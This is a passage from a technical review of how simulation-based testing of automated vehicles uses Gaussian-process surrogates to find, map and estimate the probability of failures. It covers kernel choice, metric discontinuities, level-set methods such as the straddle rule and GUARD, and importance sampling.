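The leave-one-out check that Jones and colleagues recommend would not reveal the problem, because it compares the surrogate only with results the tester already has. If the tester ran the 15-metre cut-in and got a crash, the result would be 8.6 standard deviations from the prediction, and the check would fail.

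Refitting after that crash creates another problem, because a stationary kernel uses the same length scale across the whole range. With the prior mean and standard deviation held fixed, the log marginal likelihood of the three results is −40.4 at a length scale of 10 metres and −6.2 at 2 metres, so the program would choose a much shorter length scale. The prediction at a gap of 5 metres would then return from 1.58 ± 0.78 metres to roughly 3 ± 2 metres. The surrogate could fit the failure at 15 metres, but it would lose the trend towards shorter gaps.

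### Where jumps and plateaus come from

The mode switch is an invented example, but driving software makes many decisions of this kind. At a junction, a planner decides whether the car goes first or waits, and a tiny change in speed can reverse that decision. The results on either side of the reversal may be largely unrelated.

Collisions cause a different problem. Minimum distance is zero in every crash, at any speed, so the metric is flat throughout a crash region and has a kink at its edge. Some simulators also stop at impact, so nothing after it is recorded. Time to collision can jump to infinity when the predicted paths no longer meet, and a pass or fail result is constant except where it jumps between the two values.

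Temporal-logic robustness adds more kinks. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, attribute its lack of smoothness to the nested minima and maxima in its definition. When a requirement has two parts joined by "and", its robustness is the smaller of their two values. The slope changes abruptly where the smaller value switches from one part to the other, and parameters that affect only the part with the larger value have no effect on the overall robustness.

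In one example, a car's speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds of a 50-second run. The robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in those 20 seconds, so the function is flat with respect to the throttle settings for the last 30 seconds. In one run, the car reached 119.6 within the first 20 seconds and exceeded 120 shortly afterwards, but the robustness was still +0.4.

The minimum or maximum of continuous functions is also continuous, so these operators produce kinks and plateaus but not jumps. A rough kernel can handle a kink. A jump in robustness must come from the system or the simulator, for example when the planner makes a different decision.

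### Several metrics at two intersections

Real driving simulations show these effects. Schütt, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of Scenario Exploration to Find New Scenarios*, ran Bayesian optimisation on two city intersections, each with a tested car, a pedestrian, a truck and another car. The tested car turned right in scenario A and left in scenario B. The abstract gives the number of criticality metrics as six, but the experiments used five, all of them measured between the tested car and the pedestrian:

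- the straight-line distance between them
- the distance along their paths
- worst time to collision, which assumes that both move in the most unfavourable way
- gap time, the predicted time between their arrivals at the point where their paths cross
- post-encroachment time, the time that actually passed between one leaving that point and the other reaching it

The researchers first varied only how long the pedestrian waited before crossing, from 0 to 7 seconds. In scenario A, the critical runs had waits close to zero. For waits longer than about 1.5 seconds, four of the five metrics stopped changing, while post-encroachment time kept rising. This is probably because the car had already passed when the pedestrian set off, so its closest approach was to a person standing still, however long the wait. In scenario B, with the car's starting position and the other car's speed fixed, none of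 the five metrics changed with the wait.

A plateau gives the surrogate no slope to follow. A long run of equal results also favours a long length scale, which can make the surrogate underestimate the uncertainty in the steep part next to the plateau. Choosing post-encroachment time would have avoided the plateau in scenario A but not in scenario B.

The team then varied the waiting time, the tested car's starting position and the other car's top speed together. A full grid would have needed 625,000 runs and more than 217 days, while the search used about 430 runs. The metrics marked similar groups of scenarios as critical, although path distance and gap time were more sensitive than the others. In scenario A, the critical runs formed a diagonal band across the plot of waiting time against starting position. In these runs, the tested car reached the junction just behind the truck, which hid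 the pedestrian. On one side of the band the car stopped for the pedestrian, and on the other it went through first. The other car's speed had almost no effect in either scenario.

Schütt's dissertation, *Exploration and Cluster-Based Analysis of Simulated Logical Scenarios*, defended in November 2024, describes scenario B in more detail. Near-collisions lay along a narrow line at a starting position of about 70 metres, where the road users' order of crossing the junction changed. From slightly different positions, the other car drove directly in front of the tested car instead of behind it, blocking its view of the pedestrian and forcing it to brake at the last moment. A search that happened to test on both sides of such a line would have the same problem as the search with tests at 10 and 20 metres.

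### How far off the surrogate can be

Checking a surrogate against the simulator takes a large set of extra runs, which few driving studies have. Schütt's team did this check for a third scenario, a T-junction where the tested car turns right in front of a car going straight on. They ran a grid of about 3,375 simulations, which took nearly 40 hours, and compared the results with surrogates that used the squared-exponential kernel and were fitted to about 120 runs per metric.

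If a surrogate's standard deviations are right, its 99% intervals should contain about 99% of the true results. Schütt found that the intervals contained 45% for path distance, 68% for worst time to collision and 45% for traffic density potential, a metric of her own that scores the whole scene around the car. The path distances in the grid ran from 0 to 15 metres, but the surrogate predicted nothing above 8 metres, and its 95% intervals were only 0.37 to 0.62 metres wide.

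Schütt attributes the poor fit to too few simulations, particularly in the harmless parts of the space. The results are partly consistent with that explanation, since the 95% intervals contained 42% of the path distances below 5 metres and only 9% of those above it. But a Gaussian process with too few tests should give wide intervals, and these were narrow, so the kernel or its fitted settings probably contributed as well. She notes that traffic density potential, whose predictions differed most from the grid's pattern, was less smooth in the simulations than in the surrogate. The comparison covers the whole grid, so it doesn't show how much of the error lay beside the crash region.

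Winkelmann and colleagues tested four kinds of surrogate on driving scenarios with 5 to 20 parameters. In their 20-parameter parking scenario, 10,000 evenly spread tests included only about ten serious crashes, and every surrogate predicted the serious crashes poorly. Choosing new tests near the predicted edge of failure improved the results greatly. The worst surrogate with tests chosen this way often did better than the best surrogate with evenly spread tests. Even then, the last tenth of the critical scenarios was hard to identify. To catch every critical scenario, a tester sometimes had to accept so many false alarms that the surrogate was no better than chance.

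Statisticians have measured the effect of jumps more directly, though on artificial functions. *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (Flowers, Franck and colleagues, 2025) fitted a stationary Gaussian process to 100 points from a sine wave that jumps up by 10 units for one stretch and then drops back. The model smoothed over both jumps and treated the sine wave as noise. Its uncertainty was too large and nearly the same everywhere, including the long stretches where the function was smooth. A jump can therefore make a surrogate underconfident far from the jump as well as overconfident near it, depending on how the program fits the noise and the length scale.

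*Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) describes a similar test in which the jump was 6.5 times the size of the noise. The Gaussian process's predicted mean again blurred the jump. A neural network that predicts quantiles followed it, and its prediction intervals were wider near the jump and narrower elsewhere.

### Rougher kernels and different metrics

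The simplest remedy is a rougher kernel. Moss and colleagues used Matérn 1/2 because it allows more variation between neighbouring results. The Gaussian process in the benchmark by Winkelmann and colleagues also used it. A rougher kernel needs more tests. With a single parameter and no noise, Matérn 1/2 predictions use only the nearest test on each side. In the cut-in example, the 20-metre test therefore has no influence on the prediction at 5 metres, which is 2.39 ± 1.59 metres instead of 1.58 ± 0.78.

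To get a standard deviation of 0.35 metres halfway between two tests, the tests must be 0.6 metres apart with Matérn 1/2 and 10 metres apart with the squared exponential. Covering gaps from 5 to 55 metres would therefore take more than 80 tests with Matérn 1/2, compared with six for the squared exponential. If the tested car behaves smoothly, most of those 80 tests are unnecessary. Matérn 3/2 and 5/2 are compromises, and without good evidence about the system, either seems a more sensible default than the squared exponential. By contrast, lengthening the length scales, which some methods do as the number of parameters grows, makes any kernel smoother.

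Changing the metric can remove some irregularities before the surrogate is fitted. For example, time to collision is infinite when the model predicts no collision, but its reciprocal is zero, which is easier to fit. For parking, Winkelmann and colleagues used a metric that equals the minimum distance when there is no crash. If the car hits something while moving, the metric is minus its speed at impact, and if the collision happens after the car has stopped, it is zero. Crashes at different speeds then get different values, so a search can rank them by severity. The weighting is arbitrary, however, because one metre of clearance counts the same as one kilometre per hour of impact speed.

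Rescaling can shrink a jump, as the logarithm does for large values, but it can't remove one. If the minimum distance drops from 3 metres to zero because the planner switched to a different plan, any rescaled version that still separates safe runs from crashes will drop too. Winkelmann and colleagues point out that people designed the common safety metrics to suit human intuition rather than surrogates, and suggest designing new ones with continuity in mind. A tester may also have to choose between a continuous metric and a discrete one for the same system, and Awasthi and colleagues ran their search with both.

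### Models that allow for a boundary

Gaussian process classification suits pass or fail results better than ordinary regression does. It places a Gaussian process on a hidden score and converts that score into a probability of failure. The score can be smooth even though the results are not. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019) used this method to find where automated vehicles stop performing acceptably. Moss and colleagues get a similar effect by applying a logit transformation to the results of an ordinary Gaussian process.

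Classification discards the margin by which a run passed or failed. It also needs examples of both outcomes, as Winkelmann and colleagues note. This is a serious drawback early in a search for rare failures, when every run so far may have passed.

Non-stationary models let the function behave differently in different parts of the parameter space. A treed Gaussian process cuts the space into boxes and fits a separate model in each, so the length scale can differ between boxes. According to Flowers and colleagues, this suits jumps that run parallel to a parameter axis. The diagonal band in the right-turn scenario would need many small boxes, each containing only a few of the tests.

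A deep Gaussian process passes the output of one Gaussian process to another as input. The first layer can stretch the parameter space where results change quickly and compress it where they don't. Flowers and colleagues think this often works better than hard partitions, but they expect smooth stretching to struggle with a true discontinuity. Results on the driving benchmark were also weak. In the parking scenario, the deep model's uncertainties were nearly as uniform as those of the ordinary one. Training took 71 seconds instead of 6 with 500 tests, and 21 minutes instead of 2 with 10,000. The extra training time is small if each simulation takes a minute, so the weak results are a stronger objection to the deep model.

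Another approach predicts each scenario's result with a small model fitted only to the nearest tests. This works well in the middle of a smooth region, but near a jump some of the nearest tests lie on the other side of it. Flowers and colleagues show this with an artificial two-parameter function whose values fall into two groups, with none between 0.4 and 0.6. Near the boundary, the local model averages the two groups and predicts values in that empty range. In a driving test, it would predict a moderate near miss where the only possible results are a crash and a safe pass.

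Their remedy first sorts the results into two groups by value, ignoring where the tests were in the parameter space. A classifier then learns which parts of the space belong to each group. The program adds the classifier's probability as an extra input to a Gaussian process, so that two scenarios on opposite sides of the boundary count as far apart even if their parameters are almost equal. The researchers compared five methods on 100 random splits of the data, and theirs was the most accurate in 96. *Mind the Jumps* (2025) proposes another local model for surfaces with jumps in several dimensions.

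These results may not carry over to a search with a few hundred simulations. The two-parameter function had 10,201 data points, and the models trained on 90% of them. The method also assumes exactly two levels, whereas a driving planner may have several modes.

### Separate models for crashes and safe runs

A tester who knows which runs ended in a crash doesn't need to sort the results by value. One surrogate can predict impact speed from the crashes, another can predict minimum distance from the safe runs, and a classifier can supply the probability π(x) that scenario x ends in a crash. If both surrogates use one common scale of severity, the expected improvement is

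EI(x) = π(x) EI_crash(x) + (1 − π(x)) EI_safe(x)

where each term on the right comes from its own surrogate. Neither surrogate has to fit the jump between crashes and safe runs. Winkelmann and colleagues cite one study that combined classification and regression in this general way, but it modelled the differences between a vehicle and its simulation, not crashes.

The difficulty is that crashes are rare. If about ten in 10,000 evenly spread tests end in a crash, the crash surrogate would have almost no data until the search had already found a failure region. In the 15-metre example it would have none. The classifier would have only two passes to train on, so it would not predict the crash between them.

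Some tests therefore have to go where the surrogate gives little reason to look. If the failure region at 15 metres were 2 metres wide, 26 tests spaced 2 metres apart from 5 to 55 metres would be certain to hit it, whatever the kernel. A developer who knows where the software changes mode could find the region with far fewer tests, by testing just below, at and just above each switching point.

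## How can the search map the boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios?

One crash at a gap of 15 metres proves that the braking software has a fault, but doesn't show whether the car crashes at every gap from 11 to 19 metres or only from 14 to 16. Level-set estimation finds the extent of a failure region. The tester sets a threshold γ for the criticality metric, and the search divides the logical scenario into concrete scenarios that pass, where f(x) ≥ γ, and those that fail, where f(x) < γ. The boundary between them is a few points with one parameter, a curve with two, and a surface with more.

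### What developers do with a map

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Performance Boundary Identification of Highly Automated Vehicles*, wanted the boundary so that a manufacturer could define a vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it can operate safely. A list of crashes is not enough, because it doesn't show what happens in the scenarios between them. Comparing maps of two software versions also shows where the old version passes and the new one fails. Lists of crashes are harder to compare, because the two versions may have no crash scenarios in common.

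Tu, Suo and colleagues, in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), add that safety standards, including SOTIF, call for dividing the scenario space into safe, unsafe and unknown regions. A worst-case search can classify the whole space only if the system never fails. The lower confidence bound may then rise above the threshold everywhere, and the tester can call every scenario safe, provided the surrogate is right.

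### The straddle rule

A tester who wants the boundary can keep the same Gaussian process and change the acquisition function. The usual choice is the straddle rule:

straddle(x) = βσ(x) − |μ(x) − γ|

The search next tests the scenario with the highest score. The first term raises the score when the result is uncertain, and the second lowers it when the predicted result is far above or below the threshold. With β = 1.96, the score is positive exactly when the threshold lies inside the 95% interval for the result.

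After the two cut-in tests at gaps of 10 and 20 metres, with a threshold of 1 metre, the scores are as follows.

| Gap | Predicted minimum distance | Score, β = 1.96 | Score, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.58 ± 0.78 m | 0.94 | −0.19 |
| 30 m | 4.20 ± 1.48 m | −0.30 | −2.46 |
| 40 m | 3.32 ± 1.97 m | 1.55 | −1.33 |

The straddle rule picks a gap of 40 metres for the next test with the larger β and 5 metres with the smaller one. The lower confidence bound switches between the same two gaps at the same setting, 1.45, because the two rules rank scenarios identically where the surrogate predicts a pass. For those scenarios, the straddle score equals γ minus the lower confidence bound.

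The lower confidence bound and the straddle rule differ where the surrogate predicts a failure. In the earlier robustness example, the worst result was −1.5, and the two candidates were its neighbour (−1.4 ± 0.2) and a distant scenario (−0.5 ± 0.3). With both multipliers at 1.96, the lower confidence bound selects the neighbour, which has the lower score (−1.79 against −1.09). The straddle rule selects the distant candidate, which has the higher score (0.09 against −1.01), because the neighbour is almost certainly a failure and testing it would not move the estimated boundary.

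The straddle rule comes from cosmology. In *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (2005), Bryan, Schneider and colleagues wanted to know which values of seven physical parameters fit measurements of the cosmic microwave background, and each model run took about three minutes. They first compared several rules on artificial functions. On a wavy function of two parameters, the straddle rule needed 106 tests to classify 99% of the space correctly, compared with 207 for choosing the scenario with the largest variance and 617 for choosing at random. Choosing the scenario most likely to be misclassified had not reached 99% after 10,000 tests, because the search found one stretch of boundary and stayed there.

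On a discontinuous two-parameter function, the straddle rule needed 963 tests to reach the same accuracy, compared with 4,306 for variance and 7,727 for random choice. A rule that multiplied the chance of misclassification by the standard deviation needed only 740. Bryan and colleagues also warn that the straddle rule can lead to too many tests at the edges of the parameter ranges, where the variance is high. In the cut-in example with β = 1.96, the score is highest at a gap of 55 metres, the end of the range.

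### Rules with guarantees, and when to stop

The 1.96 in the original rule is a convention and doesn't guarantee that the final map is right. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) describes a later algorithm, Level Set Estimation (LSE), which keeps a confidence interval for every scenario on a fine grid. After each test, the program intersects each scenario's new interval with all its earlier ones, so the interval never widens. It classifies a scenario once the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, and it tests the most ambiguous scenario next.

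The guarantee requires wide intervals. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) gives the theoretical multiplier for step t as √(2 log(|X|π²t²/(6δ))), where |X| is the number of scenarios on the grid and δ is the accepted chance of error. For 10,000 scenarios and δ = 0.05, the intervals extend 5.0 standard deviations either side of the prediction at the first test and 6.6 at the hundredth. Intervals that wide leave many scenarios unclassified for a long time. The paper instead proposes drawing the multiplier at random for each test, with an average of about 1.25.

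Such theory assumes that f is a typical draw from a Gaussian process with the chosen kernel. If the kernel were smooth, a braking fault that occurs only at gaps near 15 metres would break this assumption, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

Level-set estimation also needs its own stopping rule, since there is no best value to converge on. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) bases one on the probability that the classification is accurate to within a margin ε. One way to approximate this probability is to draw many functions from the Gaussian process, treat each as the truth, and count how often the classification would be accurate. On test functions, the paper's bound on the probability approached 1 with its own acquisition function but not with the others. The other acquisition functions stop selecting a scenario once its label is fairly certain,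 which leaves a small chance of misclassification at many scenarios.

### How GUARD builds a map

GUARD, which Tu and colleagues developed at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, applies the straddle rule to driving scenarios.

1. Rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1.
2. Run 200 exploratory tests, each at the scenario with the largest standard deviation.
3. Fit the kernel by maximising the marginal likelihood. The kernel multiplies together one Matérn 3/2 kernel per parameter, each with its own length scale.
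4. Choose each further test by the straddle rule with β = 0.5. The program scores 600 random candidates and improves the best 30 by following the gradient of the score.
5. Refit the kernel after every 50 tests.
6. Stop after 1,000 tests and label the whole space.

The labels depend on the probability of a pass:

P(f(x) ≥ γ) = Φ((μ(x) − γ) / σ(x))

A scenario belongs to the pass region if its probability of passing is at least α, and to the fail region if its probability of failing is at least α. All other scenarios are unknown. Implementations of GUARD should use these definitions rather than the paper's printed pseudocode, which has the signs reversed and would label safe scenarios as failures.

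Raising α makes the labels more reliable but enlarges the unknown region. The main experiment used a lenient α of 0.7. After only two cut-in tests, the probability of a pass is 77% at a gap of 5 metres, 98% at 30 metres and 88% at 40 metres, so all three gaps would count as passes. With α = 0.95, only the 30-metre gap would count as a pass.

A strict α doesn't help when the surrogate gives a failing scenario a very low probability of failure. In the example of the braking fault at 15 metres, a surrogate with GUARD's type of kernel put the chance of failure at only 0.8%, so even α = 0.99 would place that gap in the pass region.

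### What GUARD found and what it missed

Test engineers designed ten logical scenarios for the experiment, following guidelines from the US road safety agency. The scenarios included cut-ins, merges, lane changes and a braking car ahead, and each had five parameters. The experiment tested a single motion planner, and a run failed if the minimum distance fell below 1 metre. Tu and colleagues repeated each search five times and checked the maps at 20,000 random points.

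The experiments compared GUARD with methods that divide each parameter's range into bins and assume that all scenarios in a bin have the same result. With four values per parameter, the grid had 1,024 bins. Two-way testing covers every combination of values for each pair of parameters. HiddenGems applies level-set estimation to bins, and the conformal inference method adapts the size of its bins to the results.

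| Method | Share of space labelled | Share of failing space labelled "fail" | Share of "pass" region that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Two-way testing | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| HiddenGems | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Conformal inference | 89.6% | 16.6% | 23.8% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

GUARD performed much better than the alternatives, but the comparison puts HiddenGems at a disadvantage. HiddenGems originally used 33 values for each of two parameters, whereas the comparison had five parameters, which left room for only six values of each.

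GUARD correctly identified 58.9% of the failing space and missed the other 41%. The paper also reports that, of the failing space GUARD labelled as either safe or failing, it labelled 70.3% correctly. It therefore labelled about 84% of the failing space (58.9 / 70.3), wrongly marking about 25% as safe and leaving about 16% unknown. These last three figures are approximate because the published figures are averages over ten scenarios.

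Scenarios wrongly labelled as passes matter most. If every scenario in the pass region were equally likely, about one in 17 drives in that region would end in a failure. The tester could reduce this by raising α, but the unknown region would grow. A 94.3% coverage figure is a poor measure of safety by itself, since it includes the wrong labels.

To avoid running a simulation for every check, the team took the "true" results from a fine grid of simulations for each scenario, interpolating linearly between the grid points. Interpolation turns a jump into a slope and removes any failure region that fits between grid points. This smoothing may favour a Gaussian process, which works best on continuous functions, over methods that don't rely on smoothness. The experiment also could not show how often GUARD misses very narrow failure regions, because the reference data would not contain them.

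### Which parts of GUARD mattered

Tu and colleagues also removed or replaced GUARD's parts one at a time. The share of failing space it found dropped from 58.9% to 52.1% without the exploratory tests, and to 48.6% with a fixed kernel instead of a fitted one. Adding the five kernels together instead of multiplying them reduced it to 23.6%, slightly below the grid's share. A sum models each parameter's effect separately, but whether a short gap is dangerous depends on the closing speed.

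Switching from the Matérn 3/2 kernel to the smoother squared exponential labelled more of the space and raised the share of failing space found to 62.6%. However, the share of the pass region that actually fails also rose, from 5.9% to 7.8%. The team kept Matérn 3/2 because they considered wrong passes the more serious error.

The straddle rule itself made less difference than its name in the method might suggest.

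| Acquisition function | Share of failing space labelled "fail" | Share of "pass" region that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement | 49.0% | 8.2% |
| Expected improvement | 50.7% | 7.0% |
| Lower confidence bound | 52.4% | 6.0% |
| Straddle | 58.9% | 5.9% |

Repeated runs varied by about five percentage points in the first column, so the lead over the lower confidence bound is modest. The paper suggests that the failure regions were small, which kept even the worst failures close to a boundary. The two rules also rank predicted passes identically, which would make their results similar because most of the space passed. GUARD's large advantage over the grid therefore seems to come mainly from the fitted Gaussian process rather than this particular acquisition function.

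In a separate trial, the team made the planner more aggressive and mapped both versions. The estimated fail region grew from 18.5% to 24.0% of the space. In one test from the area where only the new version failed, a truck changed lanes beside an on-ramp and collided with merging traffic. A developer can use such a map to choose regression tests, even if its exact percentages are unreliable.

GUARD handles only one metric at a time, and the scenario parameters must be continuous. It would have to be extended to handle a requirement that combines several measures, or a choice between a car and a lorry.

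### Performance boundaries at Coventry

Felix Batsch and others at Coventry University began with a simpler method in 2019. They fitted a Gaussian process classifier to safe and crashed runs of an automated car coming round a bend towards slow traffic. The three parameters were the car's speed, the traffic's speed and the radar's opening angle. About 56% of the runs ended in a collision, so the classifier had plenty of examples of both outcomes.

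In *Scenario Optimisation and Sensitivity Analysis for Safe Automated Driving Using Gaussian Processes*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2021) then let the surrogate choose the tests. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, and the tested car must brake. The five parameters are the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the distance at which the pedestrian steps out, and the radar's range and field of view. The target is a minimum time to collision of 1.5 seconds, which marks near misses rather than crashes.

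The method uses two surrogates because some runs have no meaningful time to collision, for example when the pedestrian crosses long before the car arrives. A classifier first discards candidates that probably have none. A regression model then predicts the time to collision of the remaining candidates, and the straddle rule picks the next test from a pool of 1,000 random scenarios.

The team started with 100 Latin hypercube tests and continued until the search had found 100 more with a valid time to collision. In three repetitions, 71% to 75% of those 100 were within half a second of the target. The worst outlier was 11 seconds, either because the prediction was poor or because the rule was exploring. The team may have run more than 200 simulations, since the algorithm moved on to the next candidate whenever a run had no valid value.

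These results show that the tests gathered near the boundary, but not how accurately the surrogate located it. The team had no independent test set for this scenario and did not compare the search with random choice. The reported errors are also inconsistent. If at least a quarter of the tests missed the target by half a second or more, the mean absolute error must be at least 0.125 seconds, yet the paper gives 0.086 and 0.114 seconds for two of the three repetitions. Positive and negative errors may have cancelled out in the calculation.

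Batsch and colleagues also used the surrogate to estimate how much of the variation in the result came from each parameter. The car's speed alone accounted for about 42%, while the radar's range and field of view had almost no effect within the chosen ranges. A tester could therefore fix the two radar settings and search over the other three parameters.

Batsch's doctoral thesis, *Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for the Investigation of Critical Scenarios* (2022), describes a search that can either refine one threshold or learn the metric across the whole space. He also fits separate models to different regions. Across three case studies, he found this approach more efficient than a fixed set of tests.

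Boundary search can also use models other than a Gaussian process. Wang and colleagues used a small neural network for scenarios with three vehicles following one another, and followed its gradient towards the dangerous ones. After running 4% of the scenarios on their grid to train the network, they identified 97.42% of the collisions and raised a false alarm for 0.29% of the safe scenarios. This doesn't show that neural networks do better than GUARD, because the tested "driver" was a standard car-following formula, which is probably much easier to predict than a motion planner.

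### When each scenario fails only some of the time

When a simulator includes random sensor errors, a single run can't show whether a scenario is safe. The tester may want to find the boundary where the chance of failure crosses a limit, and estimating that chance takes many runs of each scenario.

*Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for camera-based systems. Its parameters describe the quality of the perception system instead of the surrounding traffic. In one example, a controller keeps a pendulum upright using camera estimates of its angle and angular speed, and the two parameters are the typical errors in those estimates. The aim is to find all error levels at which the pendulum falls too far in fewer than 10% of runs.

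They compared a Gaussian process with threshold bandits, a method for finding every grid point where the chance of a pass is above a set level. That chance is unknown, and each simulation tests one point. After p passes and q failures at a point, the estimated chance of a pass has a Beta(1 + p, 1 + q) distribution.

The bandit can stop testing a clear case after a few runs and use more runs on a doubtful one, but it doesn't use results from neighbouring points. The Gaussian process does share information between neighbours, but in this study it had to run a fixed batch at every point it visited. If the true failure rate is 8%, a batch of 100 runs has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, which is too large for the batch alone to establish that the rate is below 10%. A batch of 5,000 reduces the error to 0.4 points, but most of those runs are unnecessary at points that are obviously safe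 or unsafe.

Katz and colleagues combined the two in a method they call smoothing bandits. It runs one simulation at a time, and each result also counts as a fraction of a result at neighbouring points, with the fraction set by a kernel. The method learns a separate length scale for each point, so it shares less of each result between neighbouring points where the failure rate changes quickly.

The reference map for the pendulum took 4.41 million runs. The Gaussian process found most of the safe region after 5,000 runs, and a smoothing bandit with a fixed length scale did so after about 500. On an aircraft collision-avoidance system with three parameters, the smoothing bandit with learned length scales was again the most efficient, and at least 95% of the points it classified as safe were safe.

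The Gaussian process had one advantage in the comparison, because the team picked its length scale with a grid search that would be impractical in real use. But it was also handicapped by fixed batches, which a Gaussian process classifier trained on single runs would avoid. Bandits need a list of points, and with 21 values for each of five parameters, that list would have more than four million entries. They also lose their main advantage if the simulator has no randomness, because repeating a test is then pointless.

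### When the metric jumps over the threshold

Suppose the minimum distance drops abruptly from 3 metres to zero when the planner switches to a different manoeuvre. With a threshold of 1 metre, the boundary between passes and failures is clear, but no scenario has the 1-metre result that the straddle rule looks for. A surrogate that smooths over the jump can put the boundary in the wrong place.

Betti and colleagues recommend learning the boundary directly from pass and fail labels. They use a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Their program generates many candidate tests close to the current boundary, moves them along it, and selects a batch of widely spaced tests.

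Spreading out the tests matters because always choosing the candidates nearest to the boundary makes the tests bunch together. On artificial two-parameter problems with strongly curved boundaries, that simpler rule missed whole stretches of the boundary. It did worse than random sampling, as measured by the largest distance between the true and estimated boundaries. Random sampling also did better than the new method early on in the most curved example, so a tester who expects a complicated boundary should begin with more seed tests.

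Betti and colleagues report that classification located the boundary better than a Gaussian process with the straddle rule for simulations whose results jump, such as a ball that comes to rest in one of two hollows. They did not test a driving system, and their method assumes a simulator without noise. A support vector machine also has no built-in measure of confidence, so it gives the tester a line between pass and fail but no unknown region. This is one reason Batsch and colleagues preferred Gaussian processes. Like a Gaussian process classifier, a support vector machine needs examples of both outcomes.

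## How can the search estimate how often a system will fail?

A map of the failure region shows which scenarios are dangerous but not how often they occur, so the tester has to combine it with the operational distribution to get the failure probability. Counting the failures among the tests does not work, because the search picked those tests for being dangerous. When Moss and colleagues tested their runway detector, 571 of 999 tests (57%) failed, but they estimated the failure probability at 0.58%. If the search used more of its tests for exploration, the share of failed tests would fall, but the estimated failure probability should stay the same.

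### Importance sampling

Importance sampling corrects for testing dangerous scenarios too often. The tester draws N scenarios from a proposal distribution q instead of the operational distribution p, and gives each failure the weight p/q:

P ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ 1{xᵢ fails} p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose that 1% of real cut-ins happen at short gaps and that the tester draws half the tests from them. A short-gap test then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a long-gap test has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Of 200 tests, 100 have short gaps, and the system fails 20 of those and none of the long-gap tests. The raw share of failures is 10%, but the estimated failure rate for real cut-ins is 20 × 0.02 / 200 = 0.002, or 0.2%. If long-gap cut-ins never cause a failure, the relative standard error is about 21%, and plain random sampling would need about 11,000 runs to match it.

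A single long-gap failure would add 1.98/200 to the estimate, raising it from 0.2% to 1.2%. The estimate can therefore look stable for a long time if the proposal rarely samples a region where the system fails. If q is zero in such a region, the estimate leaves those failures out.

The ideal proposal is proportional to p inside the failure region and zero everywhere else. Every test would then fail and have a weight of exactly P, so one run would give the right answer. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing P, so a surrogate can only approximate the ideal proposal.

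Most of the acquisition functions described so far pick the scenario with the best score rather than drawing it from a distribution, so there is no q to weight the result with. The tester can instead calculate the failure probability on the surrogate, or use the surrogate to design a proposal distribution and draw new tests from that distribution.

### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues estimate the failure probability using the surrogate, in a method they call Bayesian safety validation. The runway detector returns only a pass or a fail. A Gaussian process fitted directly to these results, coded as zeros and ones, could predict a failure probability of −0.2 or 1.3, so the method fits the Gaussian process to logits instead.

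The logit of a probability y is log(y/(1 − y)), which is infinite at 0 and 1, so the program first replaces 0 with a small number ε and 1 with 1 − ε. It then takes the logit and divides it by a steepness setting s. For example, with ε = 0.01 and s = 1, a pass (0) becomes −4.6 and a failure (1) becomes +4.6. The Gaussian process has a prior mean of zero and predicts a logit z for each untested scenario. The logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−sz)), with a small correction for ε, converts z back into a failure probability π(x). The predicted boundary is where z changes sign and π(x) is one half.

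Each cycle runs three tests, one from each acquisition function.

1. **Uncertainty exploration** runs the scenario with the highest σ(x) p(x)^(1/αt), where t is the number of the cycle and α is a setting.
2. **Boundary refinement** runs the scenario with the highest [π(x)(1 − π(x)) + λσ(x)] p(x)^(1/αt). The product π(1 − π) is largest at the predicted boundary. Moss and colleagues set λ to 0.1.
3. **Failure region sampling** draws a scenario at random from the region where π(x) + λσ(x) is at least 0.5. It favours scenarios that are common in operation and have a high predicted chance of failure.

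The exponent 1/αt makes the operational distribution matter less as the search goes on. With α = 1, a density of 0.0001 multiplies a scenario's score by 0.0001 in the first cycle, 0.1 in the fourth and 0.91 in the hundredth. The search therefore covers common scenarios first and rare ones later.

For a system that always gives the same result in the same scenario, the final step needs no more simulations. The program evaluates the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 scenarios and computes

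P ≈ Σⱼ p(xⱼ) 1{π(xⱼ) ≥ 0.5} / Σⱼ p(xⱼ)

This is the share of operational probability that falls in the predicted failure region.

Systems with random results need a different final step. With the first two acquisition functions, the search then draws scenarios at random, favouring those with higher scores, so every test has a known q. The estimate weights the actual results by p/q and divides by the sum of the weights. In one trial, a simulated agent had to work out its position and then stop. It never stopped in 0.041% of 100,000 random runs and in about 9% of the tests that the method selected.

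### The runway detector

In the runway case, the glide slope angle ranges from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The operational distribution for the angle is normal, with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, and short distances are more likely than long ones. After 333 cycles, or 999 tests, the search had found several separate failure regions. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058 and had settled after just over 400 tests.

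The search found 571 failures in 999 runs. Random sampling would find about 6 if the estimated failure probability of 0.0058 is correct, but the true value is unknown. At the estimated rate, a further 10,000 random approaches would have produced about 58 failures and an independent estimate with a relative standard error of 13%, but Moss and colleagues compared their method with random sampling only on artificial problems.

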